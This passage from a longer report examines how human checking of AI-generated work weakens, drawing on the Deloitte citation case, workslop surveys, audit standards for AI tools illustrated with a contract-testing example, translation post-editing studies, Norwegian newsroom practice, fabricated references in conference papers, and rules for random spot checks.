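Six footnotes had cited different pages of the non-existent Crawford book. Deloitte first proposed replacing all six with the same book chapter, which Crawford wrote with two other people, and gave no page numbers. Rudge suspected that the report's authors had cited academics as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading them. The replacements fit both that suspicion and Deloitte's account, in which the team gave the AI a complete list of real sources and the AI garbled some of them.

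Deloitte said none of the corrections affected its findings or recommendations. That may be right, since the project also examined the system's computer code and drew on interviews. But if the findings depended so little on the references, a reviewer who cared mainly about the findings would have had little reason to check them. Readers use references to judge whether they can trust the rest of a report, so false ones can do a lot of damage even when no conclusion depends on them.

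The client had agreed to the use of AI for analysing code, but it didn't know where Deloitte had used AI, so it couldn't adjust its own checking. In September, the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), complained that Deloitte had never told it that generative AI caused the citation errors, and asked for the final instalment back. The refund, which a department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive, came to about 22% of the fee.

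Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article, reports that the partner responsible was leaving the firm. The head of the employment department told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, but didn't know how many.

The finance department also wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year and asked the firm how it knew its other work didn't contain similar undetected errors. Answering that would require an audit of reports that nobody has complained about.

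### Poor AI work passed to colleagues

Most consulting and finance documents go to a colleague before they reach a client. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that researchers from Stanford and BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, coined *workslop* for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. They argue that it shifts work from the sender to the recipient, according to Gizmodo.

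In a BetterUp survey, 40% of full-time US employees said they had received workslop in the past month. Fortune (2025) gives the sample as 1,150 people and reports that just under half of the workslop passed between colleagues at the same level. BetterUp describes a survey of 1,004 desk workers with the same 40% result.

BetterUp also reports that workers estimated, on average, that 15.4% of everything they receive is workslop. This is hard to reconcile with the 40% of workers who said they had received any. If the other 60% received none, workslop would have to make up almost two-fifths of what the 40% receive, by their own estimates. The average may cover only people who had received some, or the two questions may refer to different periods.

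Managers were more likely than individual contributors to report receiving workslop (54% compared with 38.5%). This may be because managers receive more documents, rather than worse ones. If every document were equally likely to be workslop, receiving about 60% more documents would explain the whole gap.

According to eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With ‘Workslop’*, recipients spend an average of one hour and 56 minutes on each case of workslop. The analyst in Lijo's example saved 28 minutes by not checking the brief. If that saving is typical, the firm loses time overall by skipping checks once about one document in four is workslop. But the estimate depends on people's memories of an annoying experience, and it leaves out errors that the recipient never notices.

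Workslop is also a poor measure of rubber-stamping, because a sender can check every figure in a report that still isn't useful, or approve a sound report without reading it. The survey covers office workers in general, so it can't show whether consultants or bankers check less than other office workers do.

*AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that, in a different survey that asked directly about checking, 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure is worrying, but it counts someone who did this once with a routine email the same as someone who does it with every client report.

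### Credit files and claims

The consultant experiment and the Deloitte case don't involve banks or insurers, so applying them to loan or claims decisions takes some guesswork. Banstola and colleagues studied university security analysts, whose work is fairly similar to a bank's compliance checks. Those analysts sometimes kept the AI's text but changed its verdict. Bank staff may know less about the customer behind an alert than the analysts knew about their campus network, which would make it harder to overrule a draft.

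Reading speed is a useful check on the review of case files too. A compliance officer who closes 60 alerts in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, too little time to read a 3,000-word AI summary in full at an average speed. That matters less if many of the alerts are obvious false alarms, which a person could safely close after reading a paragraph.

The results of lending decisions are a slow and unreliable guide to how well anyone reviewed them. Suppose an AI-drafted credit memo puts the chance of default at 2% when it is really 4%, and a credit officer approves it. The borrower still has a 96% chance of repaying, and if they do, the memo will look fine. The bank would need the outcomes of roughly 500 such loans to detect the difference reliably, and those outcomes could take years to arrive.

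Wrongly refused loans are harder still to spot, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. An insurer may hear about a wrongly rejected claim, but only if the customer disputes the decision. A reviewer who approves every refusal an AI drafts could therefore appear to have a clean record.

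## Accounting: how audit standard-setters treat AI-reviewed evidence

An auditor checks a company's accounts for people who can't check them themselves, such as shareholders and lenders. Auditors follow detailed standards on what to test and what to write down, and inspectors can review their files afterwards. As of late 2026, the rules leave most decisions about how closely a person must review an AI's work to the auditor's judgement, even though auditing is probably the profession most likely to have firm rules on this.

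### How an audit works

Auditors look for *material* misstatements, which are errors or frauds large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. They gather evidence such as contracts, invoices and bank confirmations. A large company has too many transactions to examine by hand, so auditors traditionally test a sample and use it to judge the rest.

The standards also require professional scepticism, a questioning attitude that includes looking for evidence against the client's figures as well as evidence for them. An auditor who accepts an AI tool's output without question fails to meet this requirement just as much as one who accepts the client's figures that way.

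Junior staff do much of the testing in an audit. A manager reviews their work, and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, takes responsibility for the opinion on the accounts. The team keeps a file of what it tested and concluded, and inspectors depend heavily on that file, although it records conclusions better than it records how carefully anyone worked.

### An AI tool reads every contract

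Suppose a software company has 2,000 customer contracts. Their terms, such as any right to cancel for a refund, affect when the company may record revenue. An AI tool reads all the contracts and flags 40 whose terms don't seem to match the accounts. For each of these exceptions, an auditor either confirms a misstatement or clears the exception because it has an innocent explanation.

Suppose also that the company has recorded 60 of the contracts wrongly, and each one overstates revenue by $25,000. The total overstatement is $1.5 million, and the auditor considers anything over $1 million material. The tool flags 30 of the 60, plus ten contracts that are fine. With invented times and catch rates, the result depends heavily on how the auditor handles the exceptions:

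| Illustration | Careful clearing | Hasty clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exception | 10 | 2 |
| Total time | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Misstatements found and corrected | 30 | 12 |
| Misstatements left in the accounts | 30 | 48 |
| Revenue still overstated by | $750,000 | $1.2 million |

The hasty auditor saves more than five hours but leaves a material misstatement in the accounts, even though no single contract is close to the threshold. This auditor is particularly likely to accept the client's explanations, because the finance team usually has a plausible one ready. In both cases, the file can truthfully record that the tool read 2,000 contracts and the auditor resolved 40 exceptions.

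Even the careful auditor misses the 30 misstatements among the 1,960 contracts that the tool didn't flag. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt or adapt, covers this situation in its *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023). Auditors don't have to investigate items the tool didn't flag, but they still need enough evidence about the whole population, including those items. That evidence can come from other tests in the audit or from a separate procedure.

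An auditor who read 60 of the unflagged contracts at random, for example, would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one of the misstatements. A team under pressure could easily skip this step, because the tool has already produced a list of problems to work on. The same guidance reminds auditors to watch for false positives, where the tool flags something harmless. In this example, false negatives matter more because nobody opens the unflagged contracts.

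Review can also become thin at the partner's sign-off. A partner who reads a one-page summary can't tell the two columns of the table apart. If the partner reopened three of the 28 exceptions that the hasty auditor cleared, there would be a 96% chance of finding at least one real misstatement. At ten minutes each, this would take half an hour. It would expose the hasty clearing but not the contracts the tool missed.

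### Adjusting the tool to shorten the list

Suppose the team makes the tool more sensitive, and it now flags 400 contracts, including 54 of the 60 misstatements. Clearing them all carefully would take almost 67 hours. If the team still has only 6 hours and 40 minutes, each exception gets one minute. About seven in eight exceptions are harmless, so the auditor may well become worse at spotting the real misstatements, as people do when what they are looking for is rare.

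IAASB staff explicitly rule out narrowing a tool's settings until the list of exceptions fits the time available. They say that auditors who don't have time to investigate the results properly should revise the audit plan to make time. They also say auditors should not adjust a tool to produce the same number of exceptions as last year, or to hide the effects of data they know to be poor.

Auditors can also have good reasons to adjust a tool. If a change of computer system in June garbled some of the data, the tool might needlessly flag hundreds of contracts from those months, and the auditor could test that period separately. An inspector can't tell from the final settings alone whether the auditor was fixing a fault or avoiding work. A record of each run, with the number of items flagged and the reason for each change, would make it much easier to tell. The guidance also cites auditors'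 duties of integrity and due care under the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), the IAASB's sister board.

Auditors don't always have to examine every exception. They can test a representative sample if it gives them a reasonable basis for conclusions about the rest. If 25 of the 40 flagged contracts use the same template and have the same unusual clause, reading five may be enough to understand that group. But if the other 15 have nothing in common, an auditor who read five of them would learn little about the remaining ten.

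### Testing everything or testing a sample

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. At its *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a speaker said that audit firms already use AI on complete sets of journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's accounts. The speaker argued that the question was whether the PCAOB would lead the change or continue to lag behind. The law firm King & Spalding reports that several board members called for clearer rules to support responsible use of technology.

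The case for testing everything is strong. An auditor who reads 60 of the 2,000 contracts at random will on average find about two of the 60 misstatements, whereas a careful auditor using the tool finds 30 and the hasty auditor finds 12. The tool has a bigger advantage when the problem is rare. If the company has invented a single contract, a random sample of 60 has only a 3% chance of including it.

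But the auditor who samples may reach a better conclusion. Two misstatements in 60 contracts suggest about 67 in the whole population, or about $1.7 million of overstated revenue. The estimate is rough, since the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 230, but it is above the $1 million threshold and should prompt more work. The hasty auditor has corrected 12 contracts and believes the other 1,988 are fine, so the audit can go ahead with revenue still overstated by $1.2 million.

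Sampling can fail too, because there is about a one in six chance that the 60 contracts include no misstatements. The safest approach is to use the tool on every contract and also test some of those it passes.

Whole-population testing tends to find more errors than sampling, but it concentrates the risk in two steps. An auditor who tests a sample has read every item the conclusion rests on, whereas a conclusion based on a tool's reading depends on whether the tool flagged the right contracts and whether somebody examined the exceptions properly.

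IAASB staff also point out that testing an entire population doesn't remove the risk of undetected errors. Some tools look for unusual items, which aren't necessarily misstatements. Others test only some of the claims behind a figure. For example, they may check whether the amounts are right but not whether the customers exist. And an "entire population" may be only the items the company has recorded. If a sales director promises a customer a refund in a side letter and never files it, the tool can scan all 2,000 contracts and still miss the promise.

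Auditors must still use *performance materiality*, a threshold below the main one that leaves a margin for small errors that add up and for errors nobody finds. In the contract example, each misstatement is only a fortieth of the $1 million threshold, but together the 48 misstatements exceed it.

### Which rules are in force

In the US, the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) cover what the board calls technology-assisted analysis. The board was worried that auditors using it might sign off without enough evidence. According to *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit*, an article by California's accountancy association, CalCPA, the amendments don't deal with AI specifically or with how firms should govern AI tools.

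In its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, asked for a delay because one new paragraph on evidence wasn't clear enough for firms to be sure they could comply. The PCAOB later issued a policy statement on how it would implement the paragraph.

In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) published draft revisions of three of its main standards. They cover audit evidence, responses to risk, and analytical procedures, in which auditors compare figures with what they would expect. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, since such rules quickly become outdated. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog* (2026) records that an earlier attempt to revise the evidence standard drew many comments about technology. The board aims to finish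 in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

The IAASB is also writing four guides to applying its existing quality standards to AI tools. The first appeared in November 2026, according to *International News*, published by Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* gives the dates for the rest.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on documenting AI tools in *AI in audit* (2025). It then published a longer document on generative AI and on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The FRC describes the longer document as the first guidance of its kind from any audit regulator in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

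| Document | Status in late 2026 | Creates new duties? |
|---|---|---|
| US amendments on technology-assisted analysis | Apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 | Yes |
| International drafts on evidence, risk responses and analytical procedures | Open for comment until 15 December 2026 | Not yet |
| International guides to AI tools | First guide published, the rest due in stages by August 2027 | No |
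| UK guidance on documentation | Published June 2025 | No |
| UK guidance on generative and agentic AI | Published March 2026 | No |

The international drafts would apply to financial years starting about 18 months after approval, or around the middle of 2029 if the board keeps to its timetable. AI tools will probably have changed a great deal by then, which supports the board's decision to write general principles. But auditors will have little specific guidance in the meantime.

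### Does a person have to redo the work?

None of these bodies requires a person to read all 2,000 contracts again, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. The US amendments concentrate on the exceptions. According to the order on them from the SEC, the US securities regulator, they specify what auditors must do when they identify items that need further investigation. They also cover procedures that serve more than one purpose. The purpose matters because an auditor who uses the contract tool only to decide where the risks are may not need to follow up every unusual item, while one who uses it to test the contracts has more to do, even if the list of exceptions is the same.

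The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) from the FRC, the UK regulator, lists four ways to gain confidence in an AI tool's output: how the firm designs the system, how it certifies it, how it trains and governs staff, and how people review the output. How much of each to do is a matter of professional judgement. That is reasonable, because a firm with good evidence that its tool rarely misses a contract can justify less human review. But a firm could use the same flexibility to cut human review without that evidence.

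Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, gives the most specific advice on what a partner should look at. Its *Impact of AI on Auditors* advises that the partner and specialists at the firm should review a tool's design, its use, its results and the conclusions. A partner who reads only a summary of the 40 exceptions would fall well short of this.

*AI related risks in audit*, an article from the accountancy body ACCA, states that British firms and engagement partners remain fully responsible for audit quality, whatever they delegate. This gives partners a reason to check the work but no extra time to do it. Partners are also responsible for junior staff's work, and nobody expects them to repeat all of it.

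Auditors must currently test every material type of transaction, account balance and disclosure directly, however low they think the risk is. One of the international drafts would remove this safeguard, according to the Australian board's summary, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026). Auditors would instead have to step back and evaluate whether they had gathered enough evidence, and document more.

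The change lets auditors spend their time where the risk is greatest. But suppose an AI tool used in the risk assessment wrongly suggests that the software company's revenue is low-risk. The current rule still requires some direct testing of a material amount of revenue, which might reveal the mistake. Under the proposal, the auditor would rely more on having noticed it at the start.

### What goes in the file?

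The AUASB advises auditors to document enough for another professional to understand how they used the tool, what data and assumptions went in, what came out, and how they reached their conclusions. In the contract example, the documentation would include the tool's instructions and settings, the list of contracts it read, the 40 it flagged, and the reason for clearing each exception.

The FRC accepts that an audit file may need to say less about a language model if the auditor used it to research a client's business and then checked all of its output against the cited sources. This makes sense because the auditor has verified the output independently. The regulator also worries that too much documentation takes time away from the audit.

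However, this only works if the auditor actually checked all the sources. If the auditor glanced at them and ticked a box, a check that barely happened becomes the reason the file says little about the tool. Recording where each source supports the claim would take the auditor little time and would be harder to do without opening the source.

A note clearing an exception with "discussed with management, no issue" could truthfully describe a proper investigation or a two-minute chat. A note that cites the clause, the invoice and the date of the refund deadline is better evidence, but if the AI tool drafted it, its length and precision no longer show that a person worked out the explanation.

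### Does anyone have to test the tool?

Standard-setters agree that auditors shouldn't use a tool without some reason to think it works, but they give little detail on how to show that it does. *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (IAASB, 2026) describes roundtables the IAASB held in the second half of 2025 with more than 240 people from six continents, including auditors and regulators. The paper reports that firms had difficulty deciding whether tools were fit for purpose, monitoring them, documenting their use, and supervising and reviewing the work done with them. Some firms certify tools at several levels or escalate odd behaviour to specialists, but practice varies significantly between firms.

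The draft evidence standard would be somewhat stricter about the information auditors use. Auditors currently have to consider whether information is relevant and reliable. According to AUASB, they would have to evaluate its relevance and reliability, and get evidence of reliability by testing controls or in some other way. They would judge which of these qualities matter in each case: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility.

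Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only once the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. It isn't obvious how this rule would apply to the AI's own output. If running the tool counts as the procedure, its result for the 1,960 unflagged contracts might already be evidence. Otherwise, the result is only information, and someone still has to test it. The second reading is safer because under the first, the tool's results could be accepted without a separate check.

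The US amendments stress controls over information technology, according to the notice in the Federal Register. Good controls can ensure that the tool received every contract and that nobody changed its settings without permission, but they can't show whether it interprets an unusual refund clause correctly. To check this, the firm has to compare the tool's answers with those of people who have read the contracts carefully, and repeat the comparison when the tool changes.

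### Does anyone have to measure the reviewers?

Audit firms must monitor the quality of their work, but none of the requirements discussed here makes them measure how many of an AI tool's errors their staff catch, or track whether auditors clear exceptions faster or less accurately as they get used to a tool.

The last of the IAASB's four guides will cover monitoring after a firm has started using a tool. The IAASB plans to publish it in July or August 2027, a few months after a guide to using and overseeing tools on individual audits. In the US, the PCAOB has proposed amendments to QC 1000, its standard on how firms control quality (American Accounting Association, *Auditing Section Newsletter*, 2026). Either the monitoring guide or the amendments could encourage firms to collect better evidence about review.

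A firm that monitors only the tool's performance won't see the effect of rushed review. In the contract example, when the auditor spends two minutes on each flagged contract instead of ten, the number of misstatements left in the accounts rises from 30 to 48. The tool still flags the same 40 contracts, so its measured accuracy doesn't change.

CCAB, which represents British and Irish accountancy bodies, warns in its *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026) that the risks of AI are more likely to materialise when accountants use it at scale, at speed or with limited human oversight. All three conditions are likely in the busy months when most companies' accounts are due.

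### What inspections can show so far

It is too early to judge the amended US rules by their results. For companies with calendar-year accounts, the rules first apply to audits of 2026, most of which auditors will finish in early 2027. Inspectors can examine those audits only after that.

GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human* notes that the UK regulator issued its guidance to set out good practice while firms were quickly adopting AI tools, not in response to deficiencies it had found. The guidance therefore doesn't show that AI has already caused bad audits. It covers both the risk that AI output is poor and the risk that people misuse sound output.

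Early US evidence suggests the stakes were low at first. In 2024, PCAOB staff spoke to a small number of audit firms and companies about generative AI. According to CalCPA, auditors were using it mainly for administration and research, such as drafting memos and summarising accounting policies. A weak review of a memo can still do harm, but less directly than a weak review of the contracts behind a company's revenue. Firms have since adopted more capable tools, so these findings are no longer a reliable guide to how they use AI.

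In Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE*, a PCAOB official says that inspectors try to understand how firms use technology, and that supervision and review will remain a key focus. But an inspector who reads only the file has much the same problem as the partner who reads only the summary, because forty completed explanations look like thorough work whether or not the review was thorough.

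An inspector could learn more by taking the exceptions the auditor cleared in one audit, examining the contracts without seeing the auditor's explanations, and comparing the conclusions. Doing the same with a random sample of unflagged contracts would show what the tool missed. If inspectors kept the two results separate, they could tell a firm whether it needs a better tool or more careful auditors. Repeating the exercise each year with the same teams and contracts of similar difficulty would also show whether reviewers were getting worse.

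## Publishing: editing machine drafts and translations

Translators were post-editing, or correcting machine translations, long before auditors had AI tools to supervise, and researchers have spent years timing them and counting their edits. *Light* post-editing fixes only what would mislead or confuse a reader, while *full* post-editing should produce a text as good as a human translation. The instructions to linguists in *LangMark* (2025), a collection of post-edited translations, require accurate meaning, approved terminology, no grammatical errors, and text that reads as if it had been written in the target language.

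An awkward sentence in a finished translation doesn't always mean the review was careless, because the client may have ordered light post-editing. But a wrong dose in a medical leaflet is a failure whether the client ordered light or full post-editing.

Translations are among the easiest AI drafts to check against their source, which is usually on the screen next to the draft. The LangMark instructions require linguists to compare the two. But a translator in a hurry may read only the translation and miss that a fluent sentence has lost a "not".

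### What post-editors change and miss

Pay rates can encourage translators to skip comparing the draft with the source. Suppose, with invented rates, that a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour by hand. If post-editing pays 5 cents a word, the translator has to finish 1,000 words an hour to earn the same. At 2 cents, it takes 2,500. Reading both the source and the draft at Brysbaert's average speed takes about half a second per word of source text. That leaves about three seconds a word for thinking, checking and typing at 5 cents, and about one second at 2 cents. A shorter deadline would also leave less time for each word.

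*Time Is Effort* (2025) cites studies from 2009 to 2013 in which post-editing made translators more productive and could produce better translations than starting from scratch. Those results are out of date because machine translation has changed so much since then. The paper also describes how researchers divide post-editing effort into technical effort (edits and keystrokes), temporal effort (time) and cognitive effort. A translator who reads a difficult paragraph three times and rightly leaves it unchanged spends time and cognitive effort but no technical effort.

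A more recent experiment measured missed errors directly. For *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Each edited about 8,700 words of medical abstracts and social media posts, in which the researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as changed numbers and negated statements. Some saw highlights on words that might be wrong, and others saw plain text.

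Translators who saw highlights edited 16% to 20% more of the planted errors. Each group had only three translators per language, so the difference is at most about eight errors per language, and the true benefit could be quite different. Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. If the benefit was real, they didn't notice it, which is another reason to distrust what reviewers report about their own checking.

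Faster translators improved the text about as much as slower ones, which suggests that quick reviewers aren't necessarily careless. But the translators worked at their own pace over two weeks, so the study can't show what happens when someone who normally takes an hour has to finish in 30 minutes.

The amount of editing did not reliably reflect how much editing the drafts needed. Without highlights, the Italian group changed about 5% of the text and the Dutch group 14%, although the machine translations were of similar quality in both languages. Highlights more than doubled the amount of editing in Italian and cut it by about a third in Dutch.

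Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as skill in translation. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) compared 16 specialists in language technology with four people from a translation background, some of them students or professors. Both groups corrected French machine translations of abstracts from the specialists' field. In the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, machine errors left unchanged made up 30% of the annotated items for the translators and 14% for the specialists. The annotations also covered changes the editors made, so these percentages aren't miss rates.

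The specialists had a large advantage because the study encouraged them to edit abstracts of their own papers. Their versions were on average about 12% longer than the machine's, while the translators' were 1% longer, so the specialists may have been adding things the translators didn't know. A translator from outside the field can compare every sentence with the source and still accept a wrong technical term.

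### Why people edited AI abstracts less

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* tested whether people edit AI prose differently from human prose. In the experiment, 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three abstracts of published papers. Some received the original abstracts, and others received versions by GPT-4o. Participants could consult extracts from each paper and earn a bonus if reviewers accepted their work.

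When participants didn't know who had written the abstract, they made an average of 310 characters' worth of edits to human abstracts and 245 to AI ones. The difference is about ten words. (The text of the paper gives 225 abstracts in each of these groups, or 450 in total, although a figure caption gives 495.)

People with bachelor's or master's degrees edited the AI abstracts less than the human-written ones, while people with doctorates edited them more. The researchers suggest that experienced writers notice the quirks of AI prose, whereas less experienced ones mistake its fluency for quality.

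Participants also rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, compared with 68) and were slightly more confident that reviewers would accept them. About half of the difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers accounted for readability, and the rest could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that readability drives confidence, which is plausible, but the same participants gave both ratings, so someone who liked an abstract may have rated it highly on both.

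The lighter editing did no clear harm. Reviewers accepted 73.0% of the edited human abstracts and 70.6% of the AI ones, a difference well within chance. When participants knew that an AI had written the abstract, they made even fewer edits, about 210 characters' worth, but reviewers accepted 77.3%, though neither change is statistically reliable. Still, a manager who judged effort by edit distance would have expected the acceptance rate to fall.

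Fewer edits may simply mean that a draft needed fewer. But nobody planted errors in these abstracts, so the results can't show whether participants would have noticed a false claim in a readable one.

### How journalists check AI drafts

Journalists have shorter deadlines than most scientific authors, and many say they are careful with AI. *On Controlled Change* (2025), an interview study of Dutch newsrooms, found that AI summaries had apparently become standard for complex and urgent subjects such as the war in Ukraine. The journalists regarded AI as a tool that couldn't replace their own judgement. Like the lawyers' accounts of their checking, these interviews are better evidence of intentions than of behaviour.

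Fact-checkers interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) said they would check every argument in an AI-written article against the cited evidence. A complete draft therefore wouldn't save them much time, though it might suggest a structure. The verification-value paradox in law is a similar problem, in which the time lawyers spend checking AI output offsets much of the time it saves.

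In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two US television journalists used AI to help write scripts for six short news videos. They said they had to edit "about half" the AI scripts for clarity, correctness and smoothness. The finished videos still had 14 identified problems, nine of which the study attributed to the AI, including unnecessary dialogue and too few facts. The sample is tiny, and most of these problems were stylistic weaknesses rather than false statements.

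The most detailed account comes from Norway, where Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) interviewed nine managers and journalists at four large news organisations around the 2025 parliamentary election for *The GenAI Catch-22*. All four organisations required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exceptions clearly marked.

At the newspaper Dagbladet, an AI tool takes seconds to draft a short news story from other outlets' reporting, and a reporter then corrects and publishes it. A manager said some reporters had written three of these stories in an evening while doing more important work. He also said reporters must review everything carefully, but the interviews don't show how long they spent on each story.

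Another Dagbladet journalist put the same questions to two AI systems and checked the facts when their answers differed. This saves time but misses errors that the systems share. Suppose each system gets ten out of 100 questions wrong. They give the same wrong answer to four questions, and their other errors fall on different questions. The journalist checks the 12 questions on which the systems disagree and misses the four shared errors.

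When the public broadcaster NRK analysed TikTok videos about the election, its manager said staff couldn't go through 10,000 AI-generated fact checks by hand. At two minutes each, that would have taken about 333 hours. NRK settled for a simpler analysis of which candidates' videos got the most engagement, and so avoided publishing thousands of verdicts that nobody had examined.

### How errors got into an election quiz

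In one of the Norwegian cases, several checks failed in turn. The broadcaster TV2 publishes a quiz that shows voters which parties they agree with. A student intern made the 2025 version, which people completed about 918,000 times. She had political experience but little background in journalism, and she understood that TV2 wanted its experienced political journalists for other work.

The intern had been trained to judge AI output critically. She used AI tools to search the party programmes and generate summaries, which she then rewrote. One of the tools, Google's NotebookLM, gave clear references to the programmes, so she could have traced its answers fairly easily.

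But she didn't trace them all. She told Reisjå and Løvlie, "Whenever something looked wrong to me, I asked follow-up questions." She didn't consistently do so when an answer looked right. She said the quiz ended up with four or five errors because she hadn't checked properly, or because of a problem with a definition. She would have preferred to do the work by hand but didn't have time.

TV2 also sent the quiz to colleagues for feedback. An economics journalist noticed that one AI-generated question used "working capital", a loaded term in the Norwegian debate about wealth tax, and the intern removed it. The colleagues didn't catch the other errors. An expert can spot a loaded phrase just by reading the question, but finding a wrongly stated party position usually requires opening the party's programme.

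At NRK, an experienced journalist tried a different AI tool for the same kind of quiz but gave up on it because correcting its errors took longer than doing the work himself. NRK had already added more parties and questions because it expected AI to save time, which left him with "an insane amount of work".

TV2's manager, by contrast, said AI had shortened the work. The experienced journalist and the intern used different tools, and Reisjå was on leave from NRK when she did the research, so we can't tell from these two cases whether the journalist saw errors the intern missed or worked from worse drafts.

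Reisjå and Løvlie worry that newsrooms rely on experts to catch AI errors while giving journalists fewer chances to become experts. Bainbridge had the same concern about later generations of plant operators. Reisjå and Løvlie didn't measure whether anyone's skills declined.

### Fabricated references in accepted papers

Some scientific papers cite work that doesn't exist, even after passing expert review. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. They compared the titles of cited works with databases of real papers, then looked up the unmatched ones by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find the paper, or if at least two key details, such as the title and authors, were wrong.

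The number of papers with a fabricated reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.3%) to 275 in 2025 (2.6%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, it was 3.7%. These are probably undercounts, because the search concentrated on references to a few well-indexed sources. Other fields have the same problem:

- **Machine learning:** *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports fabricated citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the NeurIPS 2025 conference, each of which had three to five reviewers.
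- **Biomedicine:** *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Software makes the search practical, but someone still has to weed out its false alarms. Only a tenth of the papers flagged by Sakai and colleagues' software had a fabricated reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, found that only 30 of 464 suspicious references were fabricated. An editor who rushes through such a list could easily approve the real cases too, like the hasty auditor with the flagged contracts.

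Sakai and colleagues partly blame reviewers' workloads. Reviewers often have a few weeks to judge several papers on unfamiliar topics, and the organisers may reject a reviewer's own submissions if a review is late.

This could explain why reviewers don't look up references, but it doesn't explain the sudden rise. Reviewers in EMNLP's main review round averaged 3.1 papers each in 2024 and 3.2 in 2025, while the number of papers with fabricated references in the main conference and its companion volume rose from seven to 105. More likely, authors submitted many more fabricated references and reviewers continued not to check for them. Reviewers may also have become less expert, since Sakai and colleagues say organisers lowered the qualifications required of reviewers as submissions grew.

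A reviewer could look up every reference, though it would be tedious. The average paper in the study cites about 42 works, so at half a minute each, a reviewer with 3.2 papers would need a little over an hour. As with the Chicago Housing Authority brief, checking only ten references at random would probably miss the suspicious ones, because most affected papers had only one or two.

Authors could do the same check before submitting. Not all the false references came from AI. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar, and an author could have copied it from there in good faith. But an author who tried to open the paper would have discovered the problem.

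Journals don't seem to catch many of these errors either. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) with some references that matched no known work. They report that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still in the published versions. Peer review may perform somewhat better than this figure suggests, because the comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected, and some of the unmatched references may have been real works missing from the databases.

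## Ways to keep review from thinning

The right remedy depends on why review has thinned. Hiring another reviewer helps when drafts pile up, but does little when reviewers have stopped expecting errors. Few of these remedies have had a proper trial in a law firm, bank or newsroom, so the case for them rests partly on arithmetic and on experiments with other tasks.

### Spot checks with fixed rules

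People doing spot checks tend to check fewer drafts after clean results and to start choosing the easiest ones. A firm can guard against both by having software pick the drafts at random and by deciding in advance how many to check and what to do after finding an error.

For example, a firm could check every draft until 50 in a row are clean, then check a random 10%, and return to checking everything as soon as it finds an error. If the checkers find and correct every error in the drafts they check, the long-run results are:

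| Drafts with an error | Share of drafts checked | Drafts sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 3% | 34% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The firm doesn't need to know the error rate beforehand, because bad drafts keep triggering full checks. The plan is weakest in the middle row, where two-thirds of the errors still get through. A firm that can't accept that should require a longer clean run or check more than 10%.

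Careless checking does much more damage. If the checkers catch only half the errors, then at a 10% error rate the firm checks 59% of its drafts and sends out 7% with an error, instead of 0.4%. Each missed error goes out and also makes the drafts look clean enough for light checking. Reviewers also have a reason not to report errors, since each report brings them a lot of extra work, so it is probably better for someone else to check the sample.

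### How many clean drafts are enough?

A firm that wants to stop checking altogether needs good evidence that errors are rare. If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the chance that *k* random drafts are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*k*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after *k* clean drafts:

Highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *k*

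Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996, or about three. A firm needs 352 clean drafts to show that the error rate is below 0.85%, the level at which the reviewer in the earlier example can stop checking.

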